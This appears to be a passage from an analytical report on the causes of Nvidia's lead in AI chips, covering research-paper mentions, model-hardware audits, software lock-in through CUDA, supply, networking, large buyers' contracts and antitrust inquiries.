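- The 2026 totals are partly forecasts. Zeta Alpha had counted papers up to 1 June and estimated the rest of the year. The autumn update, State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), uses counts up to 1 September but still relies on a forecast after that.
- Many papers name no chip, especially when researchers send requests to a finished model in a company's data centre.
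- The largest AI companies publish little of their best work. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7% in 2026, although Google trains its own largest models on them.
- The comparison with AMD is uneven. The list of chips for 2024 included Nvidia's gaming cards but only three AMD products, all server accelerators. A student who used a Radeon would not have appeared in AMD's total.

Including the missing Radeons probably would not change the result much. Even if AMD's total were five times as high, it would still be under 5% of all mentions.

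### Chips behind downloaded models

Another measure is the hardware used to train popular models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May. The study looked for clues about training hardware in each model's description page and any linked paper or code. A program searched for words such as "cuda" for Nvidia or "trainium" for Amazon's chips, and passed weaker clues to a language model to judge.

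Signs of Nvidia hardware appeared in 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. More than 40% of the models had no sign of what hardware was used, so Nvidia appears in at least two-thirds of the rest. Ríos and colleagues found that Nvidia led among both American and Chinese developers, though Chinese developers increasingly added domestic chips, mainly Huawei's.

The method may overstate Nvidia's share. The word "cuda" can appear in code that only runs a finished model, and AMD's version of PyTorch also uses the word, so a model trained on an AMD chip could be mistaken for one trained on an Nvidia chip. The word still shows how many popular models come with code that at least refers to Nvidia's system.

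(Some of the researchers work for Hugging Face. They published the audit in June, three months before Nvidia announced that it would buy the company.)

### Papers, models and computing power

Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured by computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined power of 17.1 million H100s. Nvidia's chips accounted for the equivalent of 11.4 million, about two-thirds, and Google's and Amazon's made up most of the rest. These estimates are approximate because they come from company accounts and analysts' reports.

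The index of papers and the estimate of computing power cover different people. The index counts a paper written on one gaming card the same as one written on a thousand H100s, while the estimate gives the gaming card no weight. Air Street Press counted 41,208 A100s, the chip researchers named most often, in the clusters it could track. xAI alone built a cluster of 200,000 newer Nvidia GPUs, almost five times as many.

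Nvidia's share is highest among researchers, many of whom learned on a GeForce, and lower among companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand. This is what one would expect if gaming cards had shaped people's choices, but at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for themselves and rent out the rest, so a professor cannot buy one from either company for the laboratory.

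### Trained users and their software

Nvidia's lead has at least five possible causes: trained users and software, faster chips, networking equipment, early orders of factory capacity and memory, and the ability to sell complete systems. These began to matter at different times, which helps to separate their effects.

Researchers were already using Nvidia cards in 2014, when the main frameworks ran fast only with CUDA. Nvidia's later advantages can't explain this, because NVLink was introduced in 2016, Nvidia bought Mellanox, the main maker of InfiniBand equipment, in 2020, and the severe shortage of server accelerators began in 2023. But the early lead was worth little money at the time, since data centres brought in only $0.8 billion in fiscal 2017.

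Coding agents now offer a way to test how much Nvidia's position still depends on its software, because they make it easier to move a program to another company's chips. If buyers stay with Nvidia because their code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's share should fall as agents improve, fastest among buyers who previously lacked the resources to rewrite their code. If its share holds, these buyers must have another reason to stay, such as speed, supply or habit. AMD's mentions in papers nearly doubled in 2026 but still make up only about 1% of the total.

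The effect of the gaming cards is harder to separate from that of the software. Nvidia might still have won if it had written cuDNN only for server customers. AMD's record shows that popular gaming cards were not enough without good software, but not whether good software would have been enough without the cards. A better test would follow students who learned on different machines by chance, for example because one university bought GeForce cards and another bought Macs, and compare the hardware they asked their employers to buy ten years later. No such study appears to exist.

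### Faster chips

Nvidia's best chips are usually among the fastest on sale, and some buyers may need no other reason. If speed were the main cause of Nvidia's position, customers would leave whenever a rival offered more speed for the same money. This is hard to test because buyers measure speed on real programs, where the result depends on the software as well as the chip. Meta's engineers got AMD's MI350X to match Nvidia's B200 only after redesigning kernels and changing their models. A company without those engineers would have concluded that the AMD chip was slower.

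The fairest test would be to give equally skilled teams the same program and the same time to tune it, each on a different chip, and then see which chips customers bought. Meta's experience comes fairly close to the technical part of this test, and it suggests that speed alone does not keep the most capable customers with Nvidia.

China provides a rough natural experiment, because American export controls restrict sales of the best Nvidia chips there and the Chinese government wants companies to use domestic ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia hardware. According to reports cited by Ríos and colleagues, it trained the newer V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips and runs it for customers on Huawei's. Chinese developers have begun to switch away from Nvidia under heavy pressure, but Nvidia still leads in the hardware they disclose. That lead could be due to software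 or to speed, since the fastest American chips still outperform the fastest Chinese ones.

### Networking equipment

Nvidia sells the links within and between servers, and the switches that connect them. In the quarter to October 2025, networking brought in $8.2 billion, 162% more than a year earlier and about a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

Networking cannot explain why Nvidia leads in research papers. The median paper at the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied used four GPUs, which fit in one server, and the RTX 4090 has no NVLink. Networking more plausibly explains Nvidia's lead among companies that train the largest models.

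The best evidence on whether networking sells Nvidia's GPUs would come from large buyers who connect them with another company's switches. If these buyers are as loyal to Nvidia as buyers of its full range, its networking is not what sells the GPUs. Demand for the GPUs may also sell the networking equipment. That would be the case if Nvidia gave more GPUs to customers who also bought the equipment, which the US Justice Department is looking into.

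### Factory capacity and memory

Nvidia and its rivals mostly depend on the same chip factories and memory makers, so a designer that books capacity early can deliver when others can't. Nvidia's supply commitments, the orders it has promised to place with suppliers, rose 63% in one quarter of 2025, according to Alpha Spread.

During a shortage, it is almost impossible to distinguish customers who prefer Nvidia from customers who take whatever they can get, because sales and prices would be high in either case. If Nvidia's advantage lies in supply, rivals should gain customers as soon as they have chips to sell, and Nvidia should have to cut prices. Customers who depend on its software should stay even when other chips are in stock.

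Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, down from 75.0% in the previous quarter. The change is too small to mean much, and Blackwood points out that Nvidia's large systems contain more parts with different costs. If the surplus of unsold servers reported in late autumn lasts, 2027 may be a better year for this test.

A shortage can also hurt Nvidia. A customer who cannot get enough of its GPUs has a reason to pay for the work of moving to another chip, and that work makes it easier to place later orders elsewhere.

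### Complete systems

Nvidia began shipping the Vera Rubin version of its NVL72 rack in the quarter to October 2026. CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius already have racks running. A cloud company that buys a rack has less engineering to do and can start renting it out sooner than one that assembles parts from several suppliers.

Racks of this kind are too recent to have caused Nvidia's lead, and few university groups have ever used one. The racks could be helping to preserve that lead, which can be tested by seeing whether Nvidia's share changes once AMD can deliver its own racks in volume. If large customers then split their orders, it will mean that they wanted a finished system and Nvidia was the first to sell one.

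Google is also an Nvidia customer. It has to offer Nvidia machines alongside its own TPUs because many Google Cloud customers want them. The most obvious reason for this demand is that those customers already have CUDA code. Speed and finished racks don't fully explain it, since Google could offer TPUs in finished systems of its own.

### Why no single percentage is possible

These causes multiply one another, so it isn't possible to say that gaming cards account for, say, 30% of Nvidia's position. Suppose a company with neither good software nor early factory orders would win 20% of the market. Either advantage alone would raise this to 40%, and the two together to 80%. (The figures are invented.)

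| | No early orders | Early orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor software** | 20% | 40% |
| **Good software** | 40% | 80% |

Good software adds 20 percentage points to the company's market share if it has no early orders and 40 if it has them. Removing either advantage would cut the share from 80% to 40%, so each seems to explain half of it. Together they would then explain the whole 80%, including the 20% the company would have had without either.

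The order of events suggests that gaming cards and the software written for them explain much of why companies usually chose Nvidia when they began to spend heavily on AI. They explain far less of how much those companies spent, or why Nvidia could deliver when others could not. Nvidia's early AI profits helped pay for the factory orders, the networking company and the racks, so gaming cards also contributed indirectly to these later causes of its market position.

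### What the largest buyers have done

The leading AI companies' contracts are the best evidence against a large role for the gaming route today. Most of their researchers probably learned on Nvidia cards, but OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged to get most of their future computing power from other chips. The State of AI Report lists the deals whose size the companies have given in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power the machines will draw.

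| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Up to 1 GW through Microsoft, and over 0.3 GW leased from SpaceX |
| AMD | 6 GW | Up to 2 GW |
| Google's TPUs, made with Broadcom | None listed | 5 GW |
| OpenAI's own chips, made with Broadcom | 10 GW | None |
| Amazon's Trainium | About 2 GW | Up to 5 GW |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | None listed |
| **Nvidia's share** | **About 35%** | **About 10%** |

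Most of the figures in these totals are upper limits, and OpenAI's 10 GW from Nvidia rests on a letter of intent. The totals leave out deals that the companies have not described in gigawatts. Chips also differ in how much work they do per gigawatt. Much of the capacity does not exist yet, including much of what customers plan to buy from Nvidia. In July, Air Street Press counted 100,128 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell GPUs in operation and 1.66 million that customers had only announced.

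Even with generous allowances, the contracts show that skills learned on Nvidia cards do not tie a large company to Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire people who write kernels for any chip, and coding agents now do some of that work. They also run a few models at very large scale. Making a model 10% cheaper to run saves $100 million on a billion-dollar bill, enough to pay for a large team. A laboratory that spends $20,000 a year would save $2,000, less than a week of an engineer's time costs.

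Air Street Press argues that these companies now buy Nvidia chips for their broad software and quick delivery, and other chips for lower costs and bargaining power. Researchers can try new ideas on Nvidia GPUs while engineers move the finished models elsewhere, so the contracts do not show that these companies no longer care about CUDA.

### Whether smaller buyers still follow the common software

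Nvidia's defenders can reply that the market extends beyond a few giant companies. A hospital, a university or a medium-sized software company cannot employ a team of kernel writers. It uses PyTorch, downloads other people's code and hires graduates who already know the tools. All three work most reliably with Nvidia hardware. The mentions in papers fit this account, and so does Google Cloud's need to stock Nvidia racks.

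Nvidia's own figures also seem to support it. In the quarter to July 2026, $49 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Colette Kress told investors that other customers would come to make up roughly half of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). She was responding to fears of an AI bubble, so she had a reason to stress how varied the customers were.

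But customers that aren't hyperscalers can still be large. This half of the business includes national projects and cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Among the largest orders in the Compute Index are up to 600,000 GPUs for HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 for a South Korean national programme. Some of the specialist firms supply GPUs to large technology companies. Nscale has committed 200,000 GPUs to Microsoft, and Anthropic is leasing the cluster that xAI built.

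Some of these buyers may have chosen Nvidia because of its financing as well as their programmers' preferences. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia has set up financing to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips, and that this may expose it to an antitrust case.

The revenue split is therefore weak evidence about small buyers. Better evidence would be how many hours customers with small accounts rent each type of chip on clouds that offer several. Google, Amazon and Microsoft must have these figures, but they do not publish them. The papers are thus the best public guide to what people with modest budgets use, and Nvidia's lead in them has barely changed.

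### Competition authorities and CUDA

French officials have gone furthest in treating CUDA as a competition problem. In September 2023 they raided Nvidia's offices in France as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, which later led to a separate case about the company. On 28 June 2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its views on the wider industry in *Opinion 24-A-05*.

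The authority listed price fixing, limits on production, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers among the risks from chip suppliers. It also expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described in a passage reprinted by PC Gamer as the only software "100% compatible with the GPUs that have become essential". Nvidia makes both CUDA and the GPUs, so its software would be expected to fit its own chips best. It is harder for a regulator to determine whether Nvidia has done anything improper to stop people from moving their code to other chips.

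The opinion did not decide that question, since an opinion of this kind describes a market and does not find a company guilty. According to heise online's *AI*, the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed in July 2024 that it was also investigating Nvidia itself, which could lead to a fine.

The case was still open two years later, when the authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, said on 9 July 2026, "We are nearing the end of the investigation", but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority has announced no decision since. On 4 December it co-hosted a meeting in Paris of competition authorities from the G7 countries about the key inputs for AI.

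The US Justice Department's inquiry has concentrated on Nvidia's purchases and sales methods. According to 鲍, officials have looked at Hugging Face, SchedMD and Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their GPUs. They have also looked at a deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. By 29 October the department had neither challenged the Hugging Face purchase nor made a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review, as 方 (2026) noted in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. None of the American questions reported so far is about CUDA itself.
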